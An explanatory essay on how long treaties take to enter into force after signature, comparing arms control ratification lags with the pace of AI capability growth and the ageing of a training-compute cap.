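# Ratification delay, AI progress and interim arrangements before an AI treaty enters into force

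## How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Governments usually sign a treaty some time before it has legal force, because many need approval at home, often from a legislature, before they can give final consent. A treaty enters into force when it becomes legally binding on the states that have consented to it. The ratification lag is the time from signature, or opening for signature, to entry into force. For arms control treaties, it often lasts months or years.

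AI developers can train much more capable models in that time, which raises the question of what can hold states to limits on AI between signing an agreement and its entry into force. For now, this is a question about how to design a future agreement, because as of late 2026 no treaty limits the training of frontier AI models (the most capable ones) and there is no sign of one under negotiation.

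Talks on AI weapons have not reached the signing stage either. In November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but the countries did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Seven of them had proposed opening negotiations, but the proposal failed. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer, the ambassador of Brazil, one of the seven. Any delay in ratification would add to the years already spent on talks.

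### From negotiation to entry into force

The main rules for making treaties are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states adopted in 1969 but which entered into force only in 1980. The articles cited below come from the text in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980). The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains how governments apply those rules.

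The Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence is a convenient example of how a treaty comes to bind a state. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI, and does not cap computing power.

**Negotiation.** Each state sends representatives to negotiate the text. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can act for the state automatically, while other representatives generally need a document called "full powers". The 46 members of the Council of Europe negotiated the AI convention with the European Union and 11 other countries, including the United States and Japan, according to the auditing firm BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. States have no obligations under the text at this stage.

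At **adoption**, the negotiators settle the treaty's wording. At an international conference this takes two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Elsewhere every state that took part has to agree, so any one state could block the text in a negotiation between a few AI powers. Under Article 24, the clauses about procedure, such as how states consent and when the treaty starts, apply from the day of adoption, but the treaty's limits do not. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the AI convention on 17 May 2024.

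**Signature** of most multilateral treaties is "simple", meaning subject to ratification. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes it as a sign that the state is willing to continue the treaty-making process. Simple signature does not oblige the state to carry out the treaty's terms, but it does create a limited duty under Article 18 not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Irish Tech News lists ten first signatories of the AI convention, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. The EU signed on 5 September 2024.

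If the treaty allows it, a state can bind itself more quickly by signature alone, which lawyers call definitive signature. This is common in treaties between two states and rare in those with many parties.

**Domestic approval.** The government then obtains the consent its constitution requires. The European Parliament voted 455 to 101 in favour of the AI convention, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). People often call such a vote "ratification", a confusion the United Nations warns against. A domestic vote does not establish a state's consent toward other states. States generally have no deadline for ratifying a treaty they have signed.

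**Ratification and deposit.** Ratification is the international act in which the head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs a document declaring that the state considers itself bound by the treaty. The state then gives the document to the depositary, the official or government that keeps the treaty's records. For treaties kept by the UN Secretary-General, the document takes effect only when it is deposited in New York. The EU ratified the AI convention on 15 May 2026, about twenty months after signing it (Council of Europe, 2026). A state that did not sign in time can often join in a single step called accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

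**Entry into force.** A treaty may not bind a state even after the state ratifies it, because each treaty sets its own condition for entering into force. If the negotiators have not agreed on a condition, in the text or elsewhere, Article 24 requires the consent of every negotiating state. The AI convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three-month wait. The EU's ratification could not count toward the three because the EU is not a Council of Europe member. If the EU's ratification had completed the requirements, the convention would have entered into force on 1 September 2026.

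By 15 June 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, according to a Council of Europe (2026) notice of Albania's signature. The table in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which includes that signature, has a ratification date for the EU and no date of entry into force. The Vienna Convention has separate words for the two conditions. A "contracting State" has consented, whether or not the treaty is in force. A "party" has consented and the treaty is in force for it. (Strictly, the 1969 Convention covers treaties between states, and the EU is not a state, but the steps are the same.)

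A government could get its legislature's approval for an AI agreement within weeks, deposit its ratification the next day, and still wait years for a rival to do the same.

### Four senses of "bound"

Diplomats and journalists use "bound" loosely, and at least four different situations hide behind the word.

A state that is party to a treaty in force must perform it in good faith, and under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties it cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to. If a treaty has no exit clause but its nature permits withdrawal, Article 56 requires a state to give at least twelve months' notice before leaving.

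Article 25 also allows states to agree to apply a treaty, or part of one, provisionally before it enters into force. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, describes this in its *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) as a way to give a treaty's provisions "immediate effect". The EU and the United Kingdom applied their post-Brexit trade agreement this way from 1 January to 30 April 2021. The duties are legally binding but easier to end than those under a treaty in force. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, a state can end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. The Commission also stresses that states cannot use provisional application to avoid their domestic procedures.

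A state that has signed the treaty and done nothing more has only the Article 18 duty, which is much narrower than a duty to keep the treaty's limits. The state can end even that duty by making clear that it will not join.

Last, a state can make a political promise, which creates no obligation under international law. On 9 November 2026, governments and technology companies backed a call in Paris for independent assessment of AI models and better reporting of incidents. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

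A document's title does not determine whether it is a treaty. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". States could call a binding text a declaration, or call a text with no legal force an accord.

### Legal force and actual restraint

Which of these applies does not settle how a state will behave. In arms control, some states have followed treaties that did not bind them, and others have broken treaties that did. *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, which works for the US Congress, collects several examples.

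The United States accused Russia of violating two treaties that were in force, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles and the 1992 Open Skies Treaty on observation flights. In February 2023 Russia announced that it would suspend its participation in a third, New START, the 2010 treaty on the two countries' strategic nuclear weapons. By contrast, President George W. Bush at first intended to cut US nuclear forces without a treaty, and his administration put the cuts into one only after Russia insisted.

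These cases are limited evidence, because one rests on an accusation rather than a finding, and Bush's plan became a treaty before anyone could see how long the informal version would have lasted. They still show that a government can want to limit itself without a legal duty to do so, and that a legal duty does not guarantee good conduct.

A state can comply fully with a limit without changing its plans. The Congressional Research Service observes that Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned nuclear forces much. Countries would likewise comply fully with an AI limit set above anything they meant to build. Each arrangement available before ratification should therefore be judged on whether it creates a legal duty and, separately, on whether states did less under it than they would have done anyway.

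The American diplomat John Bolton has claimed that treaties are not legally binding. In reply, the American Society of International Law's *Treaties as Binding International Obligation* points out that UN members accepted the Statute of the International Court of Justice, which directs the court to decide cases by applying treaties, among other sources. A treaty still binds a government that has reasons for declining to carry it out.

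Legal force mostly changes the position of the other states. If one party to a two-state treaty commits a serious ("material") breach, Article 60 entitles the other to suspend the treaty or end it. When a government breaks a political promise, the others can protest or drop their own promises, but they have no treaty right to invoke. The difference is real, but it is modest if the worry is that a rival will finish training a dangerous model next month.

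### The Vienna Convention and the main AI powers

It is a little awkward that the United States has never ratified the treaty on treaties. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties* has this record for the three powers whose consent would matter most:

| State | Signature | Accession | Party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24 April 1970 | none | No |
| China | none | 3 September 1997 | Yes |
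| Russia (acceded as the Soviet Union) | none | 29 April 1986 | Yes |

About 119 states are parties. France and India do not appear in the table at all.

The United States still follows most of the Convention's rules as customary international law, which consists of rules that states follow consistently because they regard them as law. Such a rule can bind a state that never joined the treaty containing it. *Judicial Interpretation of International or Foreign Instruments* (American Society of International Law, 2014) quotes the State Department's position that "many of the provisions" of the Convention are custom. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit treats the Convention as an authoritative guide to the customary law of treaties "insofar as it reflects actual state practices". NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, goes further, writing that the country generally recognises the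 Convention as an authoritative restatement of custom.

However, "many" does not mean "all", so an American government that wanted more freedom before ratification could argue that a particular article falls outside custom. Parties can exclude an article by joining with a reservation, as Brazil did in 2009 with Article 25, which covers provisional application.

The negotiators of an AI treaty could avoid most of this argument, because many of the Convention's rules are defaults that apply only where the treaty has no rule of its own. If the United States and China wanted particular duties to apply before the treaty entered into force, they could write them into the text and rely much less on customary law.

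### A cap on training compute

The rest of this discussion uses a cap on training compute as its test case. Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, to improve its outputs. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model.

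Here is a made-up example. A developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip does 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is

10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × (8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

(Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the true figure would be lower.)

A training cap would forbid anyone on a state's territory from training a model with more than a stated number of operations. If the cap were 10<sup>25</sup>, this developer would reach it in just under twelve days.

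A cap is appealing because it turns the vague aim of not building AI that is too powerful into a quantity that depends on chips and time, both of which inspectors can in principle count. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) takes the optimistic view that outsiders can verify and independently audit constraints on frontier AI development. A cap needs something like this to be true, because rival states are unlikely to accept a limit if they cannot check each other's compliance.

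Treaties bind states, but companies do much of the training, so a government that agreed to a cap would need domestic law to make its companies comply. The United Nations says the gap between signature and ratification exists partly to give states time to pass the necessary legislation before they take on the international duty. Some of the delay is therefore useful, and an agreement that skipped it might bind governments that did not yet have the power to stop a training run.

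But the delay also leaves a period in which the treaty's limits don't yet apply. Suppose states sign a cap that enters into force two years later, and in between a developer finishes a training run far above the limit. Under Article 28, a treaty does not cover acts completed before it entered into force for the state concerned, unless the parties intended otherwise. The developer's government might have breached its narrow duty as a signatory, but it would not have breached the cap. The model's owner could still copy it and use it for years. The parties could write rules on keeping or using such models, which would apply once the treaty was in force. Preventing the training run itself would require a restraint that was in effect during those two years.

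## How long arms control treaties take to enter into force

The two-year wait in that example is close to the historical norm. Among fourteen well-known arms control treaties that entered into force, the median ratification lag was about 22 months, but individual lags ranged from two months to more than sixteen years. Three other major treaties never entered into force.

### Seventeen agreements

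The dates below come from *Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2021), a list in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The list leaves out SALT II, a US–Soviet limit on long-range nuclear weapons that the two countries' leaders signed on 18 June 1979. It also leaves out the 1972 SALT I freeze on missile launchers, which was signed and entered into force on the same dates as the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, so the two share a row. Lags are in completed months.

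| Agreement | States | Signed or opened | In force | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban (nuclear tests except underground) | Many | 5 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | 2 months |
| ABM Treaty (missile defences) and SALT I freeze | US, USSR | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | 4 months |
| INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | US, USSR | 8 Dec 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 5 months |
| New START (strategic nuclear weapons) | US, Russia | 8 Apr 2010 | 5 Feb 2011 | 9 months |
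| Ottawa Convention (landmines) | Many | 3 Dec 1997 | 1 Mar 1999 | 1 year 2 months |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Many | 3 June 2013 | 24 Dec 2014 | 1 year 6 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (spread of nuclear weapons) | Many | 1 July 1968 | 5 Mar 1970 | 1 year 8 months |
| CFE Treaty (conventional forces in Europe) | Many | 19 Nov 1990 | 9 Nov 1992 | 1 year 11 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Many | 10 Apr 1972 | 26 Mar 1975 | 2 years 11 months |
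| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Many | 20 Sept 2017 | 22 Jan 2021 | 3 years 4 months |
| START I (strategic nuclear weapons) | US, USSR | 31 July 1991 | 5 Dec 1994 | 3 years 4 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Many | 13 Jan 1993 | 29 Apr 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | Many | 24 Mar 1992 | 1 Jan 2002 | 9 years 9 months |
| Threshold Test Ban (large underground tests) | US, USSR | 3 July 1974 | 11 Dec 1990 | 16 years 5 months |
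| SALT II (strategic nuclear weapons) | US, USSR | 18 June 1979 | Never | None |
| START II (strategic nuclear weapons) | US, Russia | 3 Jan 1993 | Never | None |
| Comprehensive Test Ban (all nuclear tests) | Many | 24 Sept 1996 | Not yet | 30 years so far |

The median of the fourteen completed lags falls between those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the CFE Treaty. The average is higher, at about three and a half years, mostly because Open Skies and the Threshold Test Ban took so long to enter into force.

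Leaving out the three treaties that never entered into force makes ratification look quicker than it was. An average can't include them because they have no final lag, but a median can, since all three went more than three years without entering into force and so belong in the slower half of the list. Including them raises the median from 22 months to just under three years, which is the lag for the Biological Weapons Convention, the middle treaty of the seventeen.

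That jump depends partly on which treaties are in the table, which lists well-known agreements and so includes the well-known failures. SIPRI has dates for five more global weapons treaties since 1960 (on outer space, the seabed, environmental modification, certain conventional weapons and cluster munitions) and two more between Washington and Moscow. Adding all seven lowers the median wait to about 20 months for treaties that entered into force, and to 22 months with the three unfinished waits included. Two years is therefore near the middle of either list, but far short of the worst case.

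### Is a delay of several years typical?

Of the seventeen arms control treaties, four took less than a year to enter into force, four took between one and two years, and nine took longer or never entered into force. It is safe to say that arms control treaties generally take more than a year, but "several years" fits only about half of them.

The treaties that entered into force quickly needed few ratifications. The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START needed only those of Washington and Moscow. The Limited Test Ban Treaty is open to all states, but it needed only the ratifications of the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, which signed it three days before it opened to others.

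The two-state treaties in the table were not reliably faster than the treaties with many parties. They tended either to enter into force within a year or to stall. Among treaties that entered into force, the median lag is just under ten months for the five US–Soviet or US–Russian treaties and almost two years for the treaties with many parties. But the two-state group also includes SALT II and START II, which never entered into force. When unfinished waits are counted, the median rises to three years and four months for the two-state treaties and to about two and a half years for the larger ones.

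These groups are so small that one more or one fewer treaty would change the figures a lot. For example, including the 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads, which took just over a year to enter into force, would lower the two-state figures. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a treaty between two states can't be delayed by a third, but it also can't enter into force if either state loses interest.

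An agreement between the United States and China to cap training compute could therefore plausibly enter into force within a year, if both governments still wanted it after signing. Four treaties in the table entered into force that quickly, but the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which also had only two parties, took sixteen years.

### What holds treaties up

Most treaties with many parties enter into force once a set number of states have ratified them. If that number is low, states that ratify slowly don't delay the treaty. The Arms Trade Treaty had been in force for six years by January 2021, when, according to SIPRI, 31 states had signed but not ratified it.

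Requiring every signatory to ratify can delay a treaty indefinitely. In 1999 the parties to the CFE Treaty signed an update to replace its Cold War balance between two blocs with limits for each country. The update has never entered into force, because all 30 signatories had to ratify it and only Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia deposited their ratifications. Ukraine completed its ratification in 2000 but never deposited the document. Many of the other signatories made ratification conditional on political promises from the same summit, including promises about withdrawing forces from foreign territory.

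The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) is the best-known example of a treaty that requires ratification by named states. It enters into force 180 days after all 44 listed states have deposited their ratifications. These states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time.

By the count of the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, 187 states have signed the CTBT and 178 have ratified it. That would be plenty under almost any other rule. But nine of the 44 are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed without a ratification now in place, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia had ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it wanted to "mirror" the American position. (The Association's text gives 36 ratifications among the 44, but its own table,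 which leaves Russia's blank, has 35.)

Some of these governments have been waiting for each other. In *CTBT At Fourteen* (2010), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation judged that China was very likely to ratify after the United States did. Pakistan had said it would sign once India did, and India's leader had suggested that American ratification would encourage India to act. Egypt and Israel tied their decisions to peace in the Middle East. The Center counted eight holdouts, excluding Indonesia, which had announced that it would ratify and did so in 2012. None of the eight has ratified since, and Russia has become a holdout too.

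All 44 states must ratify because no nuclear power wants to give up testing for good while a rival stays free to test. But this condition also lets any of the 44, including those that never signed, keep the treaty from entering into force. Whoever drafts an AI training cap would face the same choice. If the treaty required ratification by the United States and China, either could delay it indefinitely. If it required any ten ratifications, it could enter into force without either of them, and would then bind hardly anyone able to train a frontier model.

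**Legislatures.** The US Senate, where treaties need a two-thirds majority, refused its consent to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in October 1999. Even a government that supports ratification has to decide which treaty to send first. President Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue the CTBT "immediately and aggressively". By May 2010, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, his administration had decided to hold it back until the Senate had approved New START. New START entered into force less than ten months after it was signed, but Obama never brought the CTBT back to a vote.

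A treaty may not enter into force even after both sides ratify it. The United States and Russia both ratified START II, as SIPRI records, but they never exchanged the documents that would have brought it into force. In June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Russia declared that it would no longer be bound by START II, which had been signed more than nine years earlier.

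**Political change and unfinished business.** Five months after the signature of START I, one of its two parties ceased to exist. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took on Soviet obligations under the treaty through a protocol of 1992, which entered into force on the same day as START I itself, in December 1994. In the case of the Threshold Test Ban, the two governments replaced the 1974 rules on verification with a new protocol in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. (Both had said in the meantime that they would observe its limit.)

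A long wait also gives a new government time to take over and reconsider the treaty. The Obama administration signed the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Trump administration announced in 2019 that the United States would not join. The Congressional Research Service describes a broader swing, from presidents who wanted more formal treaties to presidents who doubted that the country needed them. It is therefore hard to tell whether a treaty was slow because governments changed or went through a change of government because it was already slow.

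### The Uppsala study of 128 agreements

Single cases can illustrate a cause but not show how common it is, so a larger dataset should help. In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden held a two-day research sprint on arms control and AI governance. *Signed but Not Sealed*, by one of the teams there (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues), uses the Centre's database of 128 agreements to examine why some signed agreements go unratified.

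One study measured the ratification gap, meaning the share of an agreement's signatories that have not ratified it. The gap was 28% for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 27% for the Outer Space Treaty and 25% for the Arms Trade Treaty, which had the largest gap by number of states, at 33. It was 100% for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, but that figure means little because the deal was designed as a political agreement that nobody would ratify. Newer UN records differ, and the newer figures quoted in the study put the gap at about 17% for the Arms Trade Treaty and 22% for the nuclear weapons prohibition.

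The team then tested whether badly designed agreements have larger gaps. They looked at three features:

- the number of verification mechanisms, as a rough measure of how intrusive the checks are
- whether the agreement has procedures for compliance and disputes
- whether it has two parties or many

None had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. Agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was weak.

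This helps test the common worry that strict inspections deter states from ratifying, but I wouldn't rely on it for much more.

 

States know a treaty's terms before they sign, so a government that dislikes the inspections can decline to sign, and it is then not counted in the gap. The United States, for instance, has not signed the landmine convention, so it does not affect that treaty's figure. The null result therefore covers only states that had already accepted the terms by signing.

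The gap, meaning the share of signatories that have not ratified, is also distinct from the lag before entry into force, and a treaty can be high on one and low on the other. The Outer Space Treaty entered into force in under nine months, but more than a quarter of its signatories in the Uppsala data have still not ratified it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took over sixteen years but has no gap, because both signatories eventually ratified it. The CTBT has a gap of only about 5% on the Arms Control Association's figures, but it is still not in force after thirty years.

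The three features also do not include the condition for entry into force. That clause alone keeps the CTBT from being in force, so the study does not show that drafting has no effect on delay.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues think domestic politics is probably the main cause of the gap. They acknowledge that their data can't show this, since they can't infer the cause from a null result on design. They did not test the effect of domestic politics, and rely instead on earlier research and examples such as the Senate's vote on the CTBT. Their account of China fits the theory less well, because they attribute the difficulty there more to strategic calculation and bargaining between ministries and the military than to a legislature.

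A proper test of whether domestic politics explains ratification delays would compare how long each signatory took to ratify with factors such as the majority its legislature requires and when its government changed. Until someone does that, domestic politics is a reasonable explanation supported by good examples.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the closest current test of how quickly states ratify an AI treaty. When it opened for signature on 5 September 2024, the organisation's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, hoped that ratifications would follow "quickly", according to Eunews. In October 2026, 25 months later, 20 of the 21 signatories listed in the Dutch Treaty Database had not ratified it.

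Only the EU has ratified the convention, which needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. If all four arrived in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, almost two years and seven months after it opened for signature.

The depositary's record is the best place to check a treaty's status. In mid-2026 the Council of Europe, whose Secretary General is the depositary for the convention, listed only the EU under "Parties". Some websites nevertheless say the convention is already in force. BABL AI's page is accurate about who negotiated the text, but an August 2025 update claimed that enough states had ratified, including the United Kingdom, France and Norway, for the convention to enter into force on 1 November 2025. The Dutch record shows no ratification by the United Kingdom or Norway, and does not list France as a signatory.

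Slow ratification is normal for the Council of Europe. Its convention on human trafficking opened for signature in May 2005 and entered into force two years and eight months later, in February 2008, according to the organisation's *Chart of signatures and ratifications of Treaty 197* (2017). Its convention on violence against women took three years and two months, from May 2011 to August 2014, according to WUNRN's *Chart of Signatures and Ratifications of Treaty 210* (2015). Both needed ten ratifications, including eight from member states. The AI convention needs far fewer and still has not received enough.

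Part of the delay comes from routine legal work. After North Macedonia signed the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI in May 2026, its government still had to analyse the convention and bring national law into line before ratifying, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

The convention's obligations are fairly light. It does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It leaves out research and development, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Javadi writes in *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* that mostly like-minded states led the negotiations, and that the United States and its non-European allies won a looser option for regulating private companies.

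A cap on training compute would restrict governments much more than the convention does, which might make ratification even slower. But light obligations can also delay ratification, because governments lose little by putting it off for another year. The Limited Test Ban Treaty placed a real restriction on three nuclear powers, and they brought it into force 66 days after signing it.

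## How far AI advances during the wait

The length of a ratification lag matters for AI because developers keep working through it. The argument for restraining them before a treaty enters into force has four steps:

1. A treaty waits for a time L between signature and entry into force.
2. AI capability doubles every D.
3. Limits that negotiators fix at signature therefore mean less by the time they apply.
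4. So something has to restrain states earlier.

The dates in the previous section show a median lag of about 22 months, which supports the claim about waiting. The claim about doubling is true for some measurements and doubtful for others. The conclusion follows less directly than it seems to, because negotiators could also write limits that change with the technology.

### The growth formula

A quantity that doubles every D days grows over L days by a factor of

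growth = 2<sup>L/D</sup>

where L/D is the number of doublings that fit into the wait. New START took 303 days to enter into force. If capability doubles every four months, or about 122 days, that wait holds 2.48 doublings, and 2<sup>2.48</sup> is about 5.6. The Chemical Weapons Convention took 1,567 days, which is enough for almost 13 doublings.

| Wait | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 12 months |
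|---|---|---|---|
| New START (303 days) | 5.6 times | 2.9 times | 1.8 times |
| Median lag (22 months) | 45 times | 11 times | 3.6 times |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1,567 days) | about 7,400 times | about 255 times | about 20 times |

The four-month and 196-day rates come from measurements described below. The 12-month rate is an assumption, included as a slow case.

Because D is in the exponent, a small error in it becomes a large one over a long wait. Using 89 days, another published estimate of the doubling time, raises the figure for the Chemical Weapons Convention from 7,400 to about 210,000. Neither number is usable as a forecast. For a wait like New START's, the same change raises the figure only from 5.6 to about 11, so the formula is much more informative about short waits.

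### What is doubling

The measured rates come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and describe what it calls the time horizon. METR times skilled people on tasks mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to how long the tasks take people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's estimated chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work by itself.

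*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and got almost the same result for the whole period (196 days), but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Four months is therefore close to the doubling time since 2023. The choice of tasks affects these figures quite a lot, as the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the older set rather than 89.

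A rough cross-check gives a similar answer. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR tested, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon at an 80% success rate. Together, these figures imply that the horizon doubled about every 4.3 months.

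The most capable models are now hard to measure. METR warns that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In January the set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. In a March note, METR (2026) said that uncertainty about task lengths may inflate the 50% horizons of the best models. One correction would lower them by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%. At a four-month doubling time, a 30% reduction equals about two months of progress. Because the inflation mainly affects the newest models, it would also make the recent trend look steeper than it is.

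Extrapolating the time horizon through a long ratification lag soon gives values too long for METR to test. Starting from 16 hours, a 5.6-fold increase gives about 90 hours, or a little over two working weeks, and a 7,400-fold increase gives about 59 working years.

### Horizon growth and danger

The time-horizon metric covers tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. It does not measure harm, so a horizon 5.6 times as long does not mean a model is 5.6 times as dangerous. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. In a January note on the metric's limitations, METR (2026) reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to see and use a computer screen. METR estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

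The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon can be easier or harder depending on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AIs barely rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models moved through that easier range after 2023. METR estimates a time horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the fast growth since 2023 may come from how difficulty varies across the test tasks.

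METR has started to test less tidy work. Its newest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update found continued exponential gains on some capabilities but weaker results on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

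Danger could also rise in jumps. One model might be no help to someone building a biological weapon, while its successor, with a slightly longer horizon, helps a great deal. For a treaty meant to keep AI below some dangerous level, the important question is whether developers will reach that level during the wait, which the growth formula can't predict.

### Slower and faster estimates

Naam argues that horizon charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He has better data than most sceptics, because OpenAI and Google have published success rates for AI on their own internal work. By Naam's calculation, models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times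 longer than the Google one.

A constant gap would not affect the growth formula, which depends only on the rate. Even a hundredfold gap equals only about seven doublings, or a little over two years if each takes four months. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. A few months at one company can't establish a trend, but if the pattern continues, the table's 12-month column will be a better guide than the four-month one.

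By contrast, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR investigated Anthropic and found its progress accelerating. METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own development work, but called that share very uncertain. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

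If progress became twice as fast, D would halve and the growth factor would be squared. Growth during a wait like New START's would rise from 2.9-fold to about 8.5-fold.

Even in the slow case, capability grows 3.6-fold over the median lag. A four-year wait looks bad on any of these estimates, so people who disagree about the pace of AI should disagree mostly about whether a ten-month wait is a serious problem.

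### How a compute cap ages

A treaty could avoid horizons by capping training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of such a treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt development of AI smarter than people. The draft prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.

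The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If the yearly gain is g, a run at the cap after t years produces a model as capable as one that would have taken

10<sup>24</sup> × g<sup>t</sup>

operations on the day of signature. The table works this out for the threefold estimate and for two assumed rates on either side of it.

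| Yearly efficiency gain | After 303 days | After 22 months | After 1,567 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (assumed) | 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 3 times (estimate) | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 7.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 5 times (assumed) | 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

Scher and colleagues set the cap a little below the training compute of strong models from 2025, partly as a buffer against this effect. At a threefold yearly gain, the buffer would not last long. A run at the cap would match DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, after one year, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, after roughly 18 months. Both periods are shorter than the median lag. After a wait as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention's,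 a run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which would need no approval, would match a run made at signature with slightly more compute than the cap allows.

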